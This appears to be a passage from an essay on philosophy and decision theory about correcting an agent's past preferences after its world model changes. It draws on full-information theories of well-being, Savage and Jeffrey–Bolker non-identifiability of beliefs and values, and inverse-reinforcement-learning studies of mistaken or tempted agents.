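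Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind full information theories as a bird's-eye point of view on our possible lives. Norlin summarizes her objection as follows. Appreciating a life usually takes a particular sort of person, so someone who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness would have to be a psychological chameleon, with no personality of their own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati raises serious difficulties for the idea of such a person but does not prove that one could not exist.

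Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, raises more practical difficulties. According to Gwern's summary, these include that the learning would take many lifetimes and that the judge's verdicts might keep changing as more information came in. Gwern answers that human limits need not bind an ideal judge, since the laws of physics would allow minds very unlike ours. Such minds do seem possible, but the further the judge moves from human psychology, the less obvious it is that we can learn anything about the original person from the judge's preferences.

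Several replies lower the standard the judge has to meet. Gwern reports that Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives in pairs and using a points system to break ties, and accepts that the ranking would be imprecise, as it is when people rank flavours of ice cream. Gwern also reports that Anton Tupa doubts that a judge has to adopt the viewpoint of a life to assess it. A theory of well-being doesn't have to rank every pair of lives either, and one commenter adds that two lives may be incomparable if some informed versions of a person would recommend the first and others the second.

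Rosati's other argument is about authority. She thinks that a person's good must connect with what they care about, and someone without empathy may not care what an empathetic version of herself would want for her. Norlin compares such a person to a chocolate-hater who hears that an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to order the chocolate pie. Beaulieu (1997) replies to the related point that people can hold ideals which conflict with their present motives. He argues that these ideals are also among a person's motives, so an informed self can take them into account. This helps someone who already wishes she were kinder, but it doesn't give a contented bully any reason to care what her informed self would want.

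Norlin also points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts that require knowledge of everything about one's options. Rosati might accept an account that required only what the person was capable of knowing. Murphy likewise suggests that a more modest requirement might escape Rosati's and Sobel's criticisms. Correcting a past ranking usually requires even less knowledge. Fred, for example, has to learn only where one diamond is, and he will be much the same person afterwards.

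### Desires that information merely triggers

Information can also change a desire without giving the agent any reason to change it. In an extreme case, a brain implant would make someone crave grass after learning plant biology. Railton's two-step formula handles this case fairly well, because the informed self could crave grass without wanting the actual self, who has no such craving, to eat any.

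In a more difficult example from Shemmer, someone's informed self goes through a religious conversion that his information permits but does not require. The informed self sincerely wants his actual self to convert too. The actual self thinks converting would be unreasonable, even after hearing what the informed self wants for him. The two-step formula doesn't filter out the new desire, because the informed self wants conversion for both of them.

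Shemmer argues that the adviser needs a standard for giving advice, and that Railton doesn't supply one. If the informed self wants leisure for itself and hard labour for the actual self, it may only have a perverse wish to see the actual self suffer. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the account circular, because benevolence means wanting to promote someone's well-being, which is what the account was supposed to define. Shemmer proposes instead that the adviser should recommend something only if someone the actual person has reason to trust could, at least in principle, see a justification for accepting it.

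Shemmer concludes that the only workable version of Railton's view doesn't match our ordinary idea of well-being, so we must give up either the idea or the theory. This matters less to a translator, who isn't trying to define well-being. Shemmer's requirement is a sensible limit on how far information should alter final desires. A translator would have to state the fact and explain how it bears on the desire. "Your remarks hurt your friends" meets this requirement even if the tactless person is unmoved, because people she has reason to trust can see why it matters. Plant biology provides no such explanation for eating grass, and the convert's evidence does not support following him.

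Given this limit, psychological prediction alone can't identify an agent's real preferences. Predicting what an informed agent would want is hard but purely factual, whereas deciding which changes someone could justify requires a view about good reasons. Railton claims that natural facts, independent of anyone's subjective opinion, constitute what is good for a person. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, adds to the doubts about this factual approach by arguing that Railton's analysis will struggle to achieve all its goals. If Zhuang is right, a translator shouldn't assume that an adviser's wishes provide a neutral, ready-made answer.

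### Why idealise at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks what entitles a subjectivist to improve anybody's desires. A subjectivist thinks things are good for people *because* people have the right attitudes to them. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith states the idealised form of the view for value in general, which is that something is intrinsically valuable relative to an agent if and only if, and because, the agent would have certain attitudes to it after some idealising procedure.

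Enoch compares this with checking a watch. We change the battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a working watch tracks it better. If the watch determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if Lonnie's desires make things good for him, it is hard to see what could be wrong with his actual desires. Enoch suspects that theorists idealise because actual desires give implausible answers, which would be ad hoc.

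Sobel replies that there is a fact to track, but it is about the option, not its value. To find out which ice cream a taster likes best, an experimenter will have her cleanse her palate between samples and will vary their order. These precautions help her taste each flavour as it is, and the experimenter can take them without a prior view about which flavour is best. Similarly, a desire based on a mistaken picture of something is in a sense not for that thing "as it in fact is". The woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, wants a marriage she could not have with him.

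Enoch also claims that subjectivists should favour actual desires by default, because only these connect a person's good to the person as they are. Sobel finds this unconvincing. Visitors ask local people where to eat, and it would be strange to refuse such advice because the desires it produced would be alien to them. Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Enoch's challenge to idealisers also matters for the smallest correction, in which information only reveals better means to existing ends. He says that privileging intrinsic desires needs a rationale too, and calls this challenge exactly analogous to the one he poses to idealisers. On this view, someone has to explain why Fred's desire for the diamond should count for more than his desire for box A.

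Sobel's reply works particularly well here, because the box A that Fred wants has a diamond in it and the actual box A very probably doesn't. A translator has to restate Fred's desires in terms of the options described in the new model anyway, so it has to determine whether he would still want box A under that description. This justifies correcting Fred's understanding of the options, but it doesn't support the parts of Yudkowsky's formula about being "more the people we wished we were", which would need another defence.

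### Which facts should the translator use?

A better world model is still incomplete, so the translator has to decide which facts count. Brandt restricts the relevant information to what is available, including the science of the person's own day. Loeb objects that this makes a person's good depend implausibly on when they live. A painter's desire to lick his brush could pass Brandt's test while nobody knew the paint was poisonous, but would fail it once chemists found out. Railton's account avoids this by using all the facts, known or not. Sobel points out that Bernard Williams requires only that the agent have no false beliefs.

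Suppose a patient prefers tablets to injections. She thinks that both would cure her, which is worth 10, but that the discomfort of injections takes away 1, so she values the tablets at 10 and the injections at 9. In fact, the tablets have side effects that take away 3, and the injections work less well than she thinks, so their benefit before discomfort is only 6. With both corrections, the tablets are worth 7 and the injections 5, so her original ranking was right. But if the new model includes only the side effects, the tablets are worth 7 and the injections 9, and the translator will switch her to injections.

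Her case, Fred's and that of Sobel's pineapple come out as follows if nobody has yet discovered the weakness of the injections:

| Facts the translator uses | Fred's boxes | Pineapple she has never tasted | The patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts that expose an error | B, with probability 0.95 of finding the diamond | No new desire | Injections |
| All the facts now known | B, with the same probability | A new desire, if someone knows she would love it | Injections |
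| All the facts | Whichever box holds the diamond | A new desire | Tablets |

Using all the facts gives the best answer in every column, but no translator can do it, so it makes more sense as a standard for translations to aim at than as a procedure. The patient's case supports looking for further errors before making a change she can't reverse. It doesn't support reproducing her old ranking, because someone who knew only about the side effects would have no reason to expect a second error that happened to cancel the first.

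The narrower of the two workable policies better fits the question of past preferences. A false belief undermines a ranking that depended on it, but a person's rankings aren't undermined just because they have never tasted pineapple. The narrower policy also requires much less of the knowledge that troubled Sobel, Rosati and Loeb.

But error and ignorance aren't sharply distinct. Before anyone knew about germs, a patient might have preferred a quick operation to one delayed while the surgeon washed his hands. He had no concept of germs, so he didn't believe that there were none. His ranking still depended on an understanding of surgery that left out the main danger, and a translator should correct it. So known facts should count when they bear on the agent's reasons for its ranking, even if they contradict nothing the agent explicitly believed.

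Yudkowsky offers a rough way to limit the rest. He calls the *distance* of an extrapolation short if the person would readily agree with the result once it was explained, medium if they would need extended education and argument, and long if they would find it incomprehensible. Fred's switch to box B is about as short as an extrapolation can be. Extrapolating how he would want a superintelligent machine to be programmed would be very long, because Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks that someone helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree with, and a translator with no special authority over the agent could reasonably accept the same limit.

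### Whether the order of corrections matters

An agent may have several false beliefs, and it may discover them one at a time. If its utilities stay fixed and it updates by the rules of probability, the order makes no difference to where it ends up. After learning facts *E* and *F*, in either order, it assigns each outcome *o* of an act *a* the probability

$$P(o \mid a, E, F)$$

and ranks its acts accordingly. The patient who learns about the side effects first will prefer injections for a while, and the one who learns about the weak injections first will not, but both end up preferring tablets.

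The order in which an agent learns facts can matter when the facts also change final desires. Suppose a desire has strength 8 and a rival desire has strength 2. Vivid exposure to one fact halves the first desire, and vivid exposure to another reduces it by 3. If the halving comes first, the desire falls to 4 and then to 1, which makes it weaker than its rival. If the agent learns the same two facts in the other order, it falls to 5 and then to 2.5, and remains stronger. Brandt's definition doesn't rule this out.

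The time between corrections can also matter. A man spends one night a year on a hill because he falsely believes that his vigil protects the village from floods and that his grandfather began the custom. If he learns about the floods first, he may keep going for his grandfather's sake, come to love the night on the hill over the years, and continue after he learns that his grandfather didn't begin it. If he learns about his grandfather first, he will see the vigil only as a chore that keeps the village dry, and he will give it up when he learns that it doesn't.

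A translator could reduce the problem by applying all the known corrections together to the desires the man had before any of them. He would then probably stop going. This seems fair when the translator is working from a record of his old values. It would be harsh if the man has already come to love the hill, because that love is now one of his values and no longer rests on either mistake.

If correcting beliefs in different orders gives different results, the translator could keep only the rankings that every order produces. Yudkowsky calls unpredictability in what someone would want *spread*, and thinks that different possible future versions of the same person, Fred, would probably write different AIs. When spread is too great, he wants a young AI to leave the matter pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, instead of guessing. He also sets a lower standard for heeding a warning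 than for acting on a positive wish. If some orders of correction lead an agent to regret burning its old letters and others lead it to regret keeping them, it should keep them, since it can burn them later.

Carlsmith instead argues that hypothetical selves cannot settle what a person should value unless the person chooses to let them, so eventually people have to decide for themselves. That is a good answer for the man with the vigil, who can be told both facts and asked what he now wants, but it is less useful to a translator who has only a record of someone's past rankings.

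A translator should keep the desires behind a corrected ranking as well as the ranking itself, because the world model may change again. If the patient's translator stored only "injections above tablets" and somebody later discovered how weak the injections are, the translator couldn't work out that her original ranking was right.

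## Why choices alone do not separate beliefs from values

A translator can keep the desires behind a ranking only if it can identify them, and often its only evidence is what the agent chose. Suppose the only record of Fred is that he asked for box A.

Fred may want the diamond and think, as before, that it is in A with probability 0.8, so that he prefers A to B by 0.6. Or he may not care about diamonds and may value having box A itself at 0.6. Both explanations fit the record of his choices, and measuring the strength of his preference would not distinguish them. But when Fred learns that the diamond is in B, the first explanation implies that he will switch, while under the second he has no reason to.

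A second choice would help here. If someone showed Fred that both boxes were empty and he still wanted A, the diamond could not be his reason. But even a long list of choices may not separate an agent's beliefs from its values. Savage's theorem appears to show how to separate them, but it relies on an assumption that we cannot test by observing choices, however many we observe.

### How Savage's theorem gets a unique answer

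According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Savage's theorem shows that an agent whose preferences over acts satisfy his axioms ranks those acts by expected utility. The probability function in this ranking is unique, and the utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Preferences therefore seem to reveal beliefs.

The method is to offer Fred a choice between two bets, one that pays a pound if the diamond is in box A and one that pays a pound if it is in box B. If he prefers the first, he presumably thinks A is more likely, and Savage defines "more likely" this way. Comparing the boxes with finer events gives numerical probabilities. If Fred is indifferent between the bet on A and a bet that pays a pound if any of four tickets wins a fair five-ticket draw, his probability for A is 0.8.

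This works only if a pound is worth the same to Fred wherever the diamond is. Two of Savage's axioms partly ensure this. One requires the agent to rank outcomes in the same order whatever the state, which excludes someone who prefers lemonade to cocoa only in hot weather. The other requires that the event the agent would rather bet on not depend on the size of the prize. But an agent can prefer two pounds to one in every state and still get more utility from each pound in some states than in others. Utility that varies in this way is called *state-dependent*. Savage excludes it by using an expected-utility formula in which the utility of an outcome does not depend on the state.

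If we drop that restriction, the probabilities are no longer unique. For each state *s*, take any positive number *k*(*s*), multiply the state's probability by it, and divide the utility of every outcome in that state by it:

$$P(s)\,u(o) = \bigl[P(s)\,k(s)\bigr]\cdot \frac{u(o)}{k(s)}$$

As long as the new probabilities add up to 1, they fit the choices as well as the old ones, because the expected utility of every act is unchanged. For example, Fred's bets fit probabilities of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, with a pound worth 1 in either state. They also fit probabilities of 0.5 for each, with a pound worth 1.6 if the diamond is in A and 0.4 if it is in B. With either set of probabilities and utilities, a bet on A is worth 0.8 and a bet on B is worth 0.2.

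The second description of Fred is strange, but similar descriptions are sometimes right. A merchant whose whole fortune is in one ship may gladly bet that it will sink, because he would need the money far more if it did. An observer who assumed that a pound was worth the same to the merchant either way would conclude that he was pessimistic about the ship.

One remedy is to include the state in the description of the outcome, so that the prize becomes "a pound after my ship has sunk". But as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, Savage's theorem needs the agent to have preferences over every possible pairing of states with outcomes, including one that would give the merchant "a pound after my ship has sunk" in a state where the ship comes home. It is hard to see how he could have a preference about that, or why he should.

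### Dollars and yen

*State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1990) gives an example in which neither description of the agent is strange. A dollar buys 100, 125 or 150 yen, depending on which of three states occurs. An agent is offered three tickets, each paying one dollar in a different state and nothing in the others, and is indifferent between them. The sums are small, so we can assume that twice as much money is twice as good.

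An analyst who takes a dollar to be worth the same in every state will conclude that the agent thinks the three exchange rates equally likely. But the same tickets pay 100, 125 and 150 yen. An analyst who takes a yen to be worth the same in every state will reason that the agent can be indifferent only if

$$100\,p_1 = 125\,p_2 = 150\,p_3$$

which gives probabilities of about 0.405, 0.324 and 0.270. Each analyst gets a unique answer, and no further choice between tickets will show which is right, since every prize in one currency is also a prize in the other. It might help to know where the agent does her shopping. Even then, neither currency need have a constant value to her.

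Uniqueness is also relative to the rule for combining probabilities with utilities. *Realism and representations in decision theory* notes that a probability function can be unique under one rule, and yet other functions may produce the same preferences under other rules. One of its examples replaces each probability *p* with 9*p* + 1, so that certainty becomes 10. The ranking of acts stays the same if we multiply each outcome's utility by the new number and then subtract the utility once. This matters less to a translator, because 9*p* + 1 puts events in the same order of likelihood as *p*, whereas the two analysts of the currency tickets disagree about which exchange rate the agent thinks most likely.

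### Jeffrey–Bolker rotation

Jeffrey's theory avoids Savage's impossible acts by defining preferences over propositions. An agent prefers X to Y if she would rather learn that X is true than that Y is. The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the possible worlds where it is true, weighted by their probabilities. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true.

The price is that preferences fix beliefs even less firmly than in Savage's theory. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, sets out a result that the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in 1966. Measure utility so that a proposition certain to be true has utility 0. Then choose any number *c* that keeps 1 + *cU*(X) safely above zero for every proposition X. The following probabilities and utilities produce exactly the same preferences as *P* and *U*:

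$$P_c(X) = P(X)\,\bigl(1 + c\,U(X)\bigr), \qquad U_c(X) = U(X)\,\frac{1 + c}{1 + c\,U(X)}$$

The factor 1 + *c* in the second formula only changes the unit of utility, so we can leave it out. Demski calls the change Jeffrey–Bolker rotation, because it amounts to moving the axes in a diagram that plots probability against probability times utility.

Suppose a grower can sow a safe seed, which always gives a middling harvest, or a risky one, which gives either a good harvest or a bad one. On one description of her, the three harvests have probability 1/3 each and utilities 1, 0 and −1. With *c* = 1/2, the formulas turn these into probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 and utilities 2/3, 0 and −2. (It may seem odd to give her own choice of seed a probability, but only the chances given each seed affect what she prefers.)

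The table lists every proposition that we can form from the three harvests, except the impossible one.

| Harvest | Probability, first description | Utility, first description | Probability, second description | Utility, second description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Good or middling | 2/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 2/5 |
| Middling (the safe seed) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Good or bad (the risky seed) | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
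| Good, middling or bad | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Middling or bad | 2/3 | −1/2 | 1/2 | −2/3 |
| Bad | 1/3 | −1 | 1/6 | −2 |

For example, "good or middling" on the second description has utility (1/2 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 0) ÷ 5/6 = 2/5. Both descriptions rank the propositions in the same order, and the same three propositions tie on both.

The product of probability and utility is the same on both descriptions for each harvest (1/3, 0 and −1/3), and so for every combination of harvests. A proposition with utility *U* on the first description has utility *U*/(1 + *U*/2) on the second. As long as the denominator is positive, the second utility increases with the first, so both descriptions rank propositions in the same order.

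The grower thinks a good harvest is as likely as a bad one on the first description, and three times as likely on the second. We can still infer something about her beliefs from her preferences. When two propositions are equally desirable, the formulas multiply their probabilities by the same factor, so their relative likelihood stays fixed. For example, "good or bad" is twice as probable as "middling" on both descriptions. But her preferences don't determine how she compares the likelihood of things she wants with that of things she dreads.

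In this example, *c* can be any number strictly between −1 and 1, so her probability for a good harvest can be anywhere between 0 and 2/3. If her utilities had neither an upper nor a lower limit, only *c* = 0 would be allowed and the ambiguity would disappear. But Joyce thinks agents have compelling reasons not to have unlimited utilities, which cause problems with bets like the St. Petersburg game, whose expected utility is infinite.

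### When the ambiguity changes a correction

The grower is indifferent between the two seeds. In the first description, she thinks the risky seed has a 1/2 chance of a good harvest. In the second, she thinks it has a 3/4 chance, but she dreads a bad harvest three times as much as she wants a good one. A translator has to correct her beliefs.

Suppose first that she runs a soil test, which is twice as likely to come out positive if the risky seed will do well as if it won't, and the result is positive. On the first description, her odds on a good harvest from that seed go from 1:1 to 2:1, and its expected utility rises from 0 to 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. On the second, her odds go from 3:1 to 6:1, and its expected utility rises to 6/7 × 2/3 − 1/7 × 2 = 2/7. She sows the risky seed on either description. The ambiguity does no harm as long as the agent learns from evidence that her old model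 could represent, because rotation preserves the ranking of propositions that include the evidence.

Suppose instead that she adopts a new theory of plant disease, on which the risky seed has a 2/3 chance of a good harvest. The translator keeps her utilities and replaces her probabilities. On the first description, the risky seed is worth 1/3 and she should sow it. On the second, it is worth 2/3 × 2/3 − 1/3 × 2 = −2/9 and she should sow the safe one. The results differ because the new theory raises her estimate of the chance if it used to be 1/2 and lowers it if it used to be 3/4, and her old choices don't show which it was.

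In general, she should switch to the risky seed when its new chance of success is above her old estimate. Her indifference is compatible with any old estimate strictly between 0 and 1, so unless the new theory makes the outcome certain, it is good news under some admissible descriptions and bad news under others. A change of world model will often be of this second kind, since the old model may have been unable to represent the evidence for the new one.

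Demski gives a more extreme example, in which an agent wants to maximise love. The agent cannot give any utility to a universe where love isn't real, and it seems to ignore evidence that it lives in one. We can interpret it as not caring what happens in such a universe, or as thinking such a universe extremely improbable. Demski regards the two interpretations as equally valid as far as the agent's choices go.

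In a milder version, the agent cares a little. It can work on project L, which pays off only if love is real, or project N, which pays off only if it isn't. The agent might put the probability that love is real at 0.99, with L worth 1 and N worth 10 when they pay off, or at 0.5, with L worth 1.98 and N worth 0.2. In both cases L has an expected utility of 0.99 and N has 0.1, so the agent works on L. If a better model puts the probability at 0.5, correcting the agent in the first case makes it switch to N, which now has an expected utility of 5, compared with 0.5 for L. In the second case the agent already had the right probability and should carry on with L.

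A translator might hope to avoid the problem by never separating the two quantities. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, an online essay that recommends the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, argues that agents need only have expectations about events, which can be about tables as easily as about quarks. They need no utility function over complete physical worlds. A reviewer replied that this gives at most a hint of a solution to the problem of changing ontologies, because someone still has to explain what language the propositions are in and how the agent revises their desirability. Working with expectations alone is enough when the grower tests her soil. When she adopts the new theory of disease, the translator has to take her old probabilities out of those expectations before it can put the new ones in. (Policy alignment avoids that step only because the helper keeps using the person's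 own probabilities.)

### Goals and decision procedures

So far we have assumed that the agent chooses well by its own beliefs and values. People often don't, and this creates a different ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows how the environment works and what the agent would do in every state, which is the agent's policy. More observation would teach this observer nothing. The observer must split the policy into a reward function, which expresses what the agent wants, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann list false beliefs among the ways people fall short of rationality, so Fred's mistake about the diamond would belong to his planner.

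Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof takes one line, since we can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the policy regardless. So Fred's request for box A is compatible with each of the following:

- He wants the diamond, and his planner is sensible apart from a mistake about where it is.
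- He wants to avoid the diamond, and his planner makes the same mistake and also picks whatever it expects to be worst for him.
- He wants nothing, and his planner always asks for A.
- He wants to do exactly what he does, and his planner simply takes the most rewarding action available.

If we correct Fred's planner, the first Fred should get box B and the second should get box A, because it is empty. The third has no preference, and the fourth should keep asking for A.

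Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the last two kinds of explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward together. They show that these empty explanations are always about as simple as the simplest one that fits the policy. Given any planner and reward that fit, a program can run the planner on the reward to obtain the policy. A few more lines of code then turn the policy into either a planner that ignores rewards or a reward for following the policy.

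They also show that reversing both the planner and the reward, as in the second explanation of Fred, hardly changes the length of the program, since it only adds two minus signs. So the explanation that someone competently pursues a goal is about as simple as the explanation that they incompetently pursue its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would find reasonable is more complicated than the empty ones. Their evidence is qualitative. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of a person would have to include the strength of such biases in each case. People's judgements about what is irrational also vary between cultures and even with the order of questions.

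They also concede that program length depends on the programming language, and that someone could design a language in which the reasonable explanation was the shortest. The result about minus signs is harder to dispute than the conjecture, because it assumes only that a short program can reverse a planner and a reward, which is true in any ordinary language. That result is enough to show that we can't use simplicity to decide whether Fred likes diamonds or hates them.

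This ambiguity is separate from the one between beliefs and values. Even if we assume that the grower is perfectly rational, which fixes her planner, her choices still fit both columns of utilities. We can also know everything that Fred believes and still be unable to explain his behaviour. If he knows that the diamond is in B and asks for A, he may dislike diamonds or be bad at getting what he wants. Evidence about how confident an agent is helps us separate its beliefs from its values, and assumptions about how competent it is help us separate its values from its planner. A translator working from an ordinary person's choices faces both ambiguities.

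### What the results imply for correcting

The theorems concern what an observer can work out from choices, and an agent may have beliefs that its choices don't reveal. So there may still be a fact about which of Fred's preferences rested on a false belief, and therefore something for a translator to correct.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that economists have traditionally been sceptical of claims about beliefs and desires that go beyond what preferences can establish, which may be one reason they have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory. Joyce thinks this scepticism is a relic of behaviourism. He argues that if preferences determined beliefs, the grower could have no opinion about whether a good harvest was likelier than a bad one, though she could acquire one by wanting good harvests more intensely. But how strongly people want things doesn't limit what they can believe.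 A Buddhist who had extinguished every desire could still think some events unlikely. The discussion of *Subjective naturalism in decision theory*, a LessWrong post, treats the spread of possible probabilities as imprecision built into the theory. This fairly describes what an observer knows about the grower, but she may know exactly how likely she thinks a good harvest is.

Anyone who asks whether a preference rested on a false belief assumes that beliefs are more than a way of summarising choices. If they were only that, the two descriptions of the grower would be equally true. The new theory of plant disease would then be neither good nor bad news for her, which is hard to accept.

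Joyce's own solution places requirements directly on an agent's confidence as well as on its preferences. Very little information about confidence may be needed. If the grower is equally confident of a good harvest and a bad one, then (1 + *c*)/3 must equal (1 − *c*)/3, so *c* is 0 and the first description is the right one. Her choices could not establish this, but other evidence might.

Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people constantly judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and often agree. They infer that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they call *normative assumptions*. They hope that a few of these assumptions, together with enough data, would allow an observer to infer the rest.

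Some assumptions of this kind are easy to defend. A pound is worth about the same to most people whether a coin lands heads or tails, and hardly anyone systematically chooses what they expect to be worst for them. Others need checking in each case. The assumption that a pound is worth the same whichever way an event turns out fails for the merchant with one ship, and it may fail whenever the event also affects how much the agent needs the prize.

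A translator may not need to separate belief from value exactly. If the translator can reasonably assume that the grower's old estimate for the risky seed was between 0.4 and 0.6, then a new estimate of 2/3 is higher than the old one on every remaining description of her beliefs and values, and the translator can correct her indifference in favour of that seed. If the new estimate were 0.55, it would be higher than the old one on some of those descriptions and lower on others, and the translator would have to find out more about what she used to believe.

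## Other evidence that can separate beliefs from values

The grower could have told someone how likely she thought a good harvest was, bet on the harvest, or kept notes. Such evidence can separate her beliefs from her values where her choices between seeds alone could not, though each kind needs its own assumption.

### Bets and stated beliefs

If Fred says, before anyone opens a box, that he is fairly sure the diamond is in A, we have some reason to think he asked for A because of that belief. We have to assume that he is honest and knows what he believes. He may also find it hard to put a number on his confidence.

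Wagers can supply the number. The economists Botond Köszegi and Matthew Rabin have argued that choices over wagers can reveal a mistaken belief, and that knowing about the mistake can change how we should interpret another choice. To see how this could work, suppose Fred would pay up to £60 to have box A instead of box B, and up to £100 for the diamond on its own. If *p* is his probability that the diamond is in A, and box A itself is worth *v* pounds to him, then

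$$60 = 100p - 100(1-p) + v = 100(2p-1) + v$$

We can't work out *p* and *v* separately from the payment alone. If small side bets show that *p* is 0.8, then *v* is 0 and Fred was paying only for a better chance of the diamond. Once he learns that it is in B with probability 0.95, he should prefer B by £90. But if the bets show that *p* is 0.3, he thought all along that the diamond was probably in B, so *v* must be £100 and he should still prefer A by £10. He should switch to B only if *p* is above 0.35, so a rough estimate of *p* from his bets would usually be enough to decide whether to correct his ranking.

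The calculation assumes that a pound is worth the same to Fred wherever the diamond is, which his bets can't establish. It also assumes that he doesn't treat the offer of a bet as evidence about where the diamond is. If a stranger who may have looked inside the boxes offers to bet against A, Fred might refuse even though he was confident in A before the offer.

Fred also has to make the bets while he still holds the old belief, because afterwards he can only report that belief from memory. He can bet only on events that his old model can describe. The crystal collector with an ancient view of matter could have bet on whether a stone would scratch glass, but not on how its atoms were arranged.

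### Restaurants, temptation and mistakes

An observer who has no bets or statements from the agent must weigh a false belief against other explanations of what the agent did. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a program that does this for someone walking to a restaurant. The program covers many possible walkers, who differ in how much they like each restaurant, which ones they think are open, how randomly they choose and whether they give in to temptation. It multiplies each walker's initial probability by the probability that such a walker would take the observed route.

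The program represents temptation as *hyperbolic discounting*. In one version, a reward *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *d*) of its full value. So 100 dollars now beats 110 dollars tomorrow, which counts as 55. But 110 dollars in 31 days, which counts as 3.44, beats 100 dollars in 30 days, which counts as 3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, the person changes their mind and takes the 100 dollars. A *naive* agent doesn't foresee such changes of mind, while a *sophisticated* one does and will make an effort to avoid temptation.

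The study used two main episodes. In one, a walker starts along the shortest path to a vegetarian café but turns aside on the way and eats at a donut shop, although another branch of the shop was slightly closer to where he started. In the other, a walker reaches the café by a longer route that avoids passing the donut shop.

In the first experiment, 120 people rated explanations of these walks. They knew that the walker had accurate information about the restaurants, and they had seen two earlier walks that suggested the walker preferred the café. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that the first walker gave in to temptation and the second avoided it.

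Evans and colleagues then withheld this information, so that false belief, preference and time inconsistency were all possible explanations. They also added a closed noodle shop to the second episode. This time people wrote their own explanations, 31 for the first episode and 40 for the second. Perhaps the first walker didn't know about the closer donut shop, or liked the farther one better, or couldn't resist the farther one when he passed it. The second walker might have set out for the noodle shop and found it closed.

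The three leading kinds of explanation in each episode were the same for people and the program, and false beliefs and preferences ranked above time inconsistency. The temptation explanation works only if the first walker likes the café more than the donut shop, but not by enough to walk past the donut shop. The program began by treating all values within a range as equally likely, so it gave this specific combination little weight.

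The explanations of the first walk call for different corrections. If the walker didn't know about the closer donut shop, a translator should now rank it above the farther one. If he likes the farther one better, nothing needs correcting. The naive walker is a harder case, because he is right about the restaurants but wrong about what he will do when he passes the donuts. If he learned this about himself, he might take the longer route, but he would like the café just as much as before.

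In a third experiment, 50 people saw someone choose the donut shop twice and the café once, with the café visit following the longer route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the participants agreed. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority, but an even split is within their 7-point margin of error. All three experiments use human judgement as the standard. The walkers were invented, so agreement between people and the program doesn't show that either would be right about a real person. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

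### Learning someone's wrong model of how things work

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied people who are wrong about what their actions will do. They first watched a person do tasks whose goals they already knew, and inferred the model of the world that would make the person's actions sensible. They then used that model to interpret the person's actions on tasks whose goals they didn't know.

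They assume that someone in state *s* chooses action *a* with a probability proportional to exp *Q*(*s*, *a*), where

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

Here *R* is the reward, *T* is the person's belief about which state *s*′ will follow, *V* is the value they expect from there on, and γ discounts the future. Ordinary methods for inferring rewards assume that *T* matches how the environment actually works. Reddy and colleagues instead first fix *R* and look for the *T* that best explains the person's actions. They can then fix *T* and look for *R*.

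One known task isn't enough for the first stage. If we only see a man trying to reach one door, we can explain everything he does by supposing he thinks every step leads straight to it. Several tasks with different goals rule this out, because the same beliefs about the world have to explain what he does in all of them. Reddy and colleagues also sometimes assume that the person's model of the world isn't too inaccurate.

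In a simulated grid world, a standard method that assumes users have correct beliefs failed to learn the rewards of a misguided user. The same method learned them accurately when given the user's model from the first stage. Estimating the rewards and the user's model together worked better than chance, but much worse than the two-stage method.

They then asked 12 people to play *Lunar Lander*, a game where players use thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. People often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. The model that best explained their play assumed a slower game speed than the real one. When a computer used this model to guess where each player was trying to go, and fired the thrusters that would take the craft there, players crashed less and succeeded more often. Their average agreement that their intended actions had been carried out rose from 2.75 to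 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

The user study tested only assistance. Reddy and colleagues tried to recover unknown values only with simulated users. Nobody could check the inferred model against the players' actual beliefs. Reddy and colleagues point out that a player might know exactly how the game works but still plan with a simplified version because the full one is too hard to use at speed. That player would have no false belief to correct, even though their choices would look the same as those of someone who did.

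A translator's main difficulty is finding tasks with known goals. In *Lunar Lander*, the flags mark the goal. If Fred had often searched other people's boxes for diamonds for a wage, with no attachment to any of the boxes, those searches might show how he judges where a diamond is. They would help the translator interpret his request for box A only if he judged its contents in the same way.

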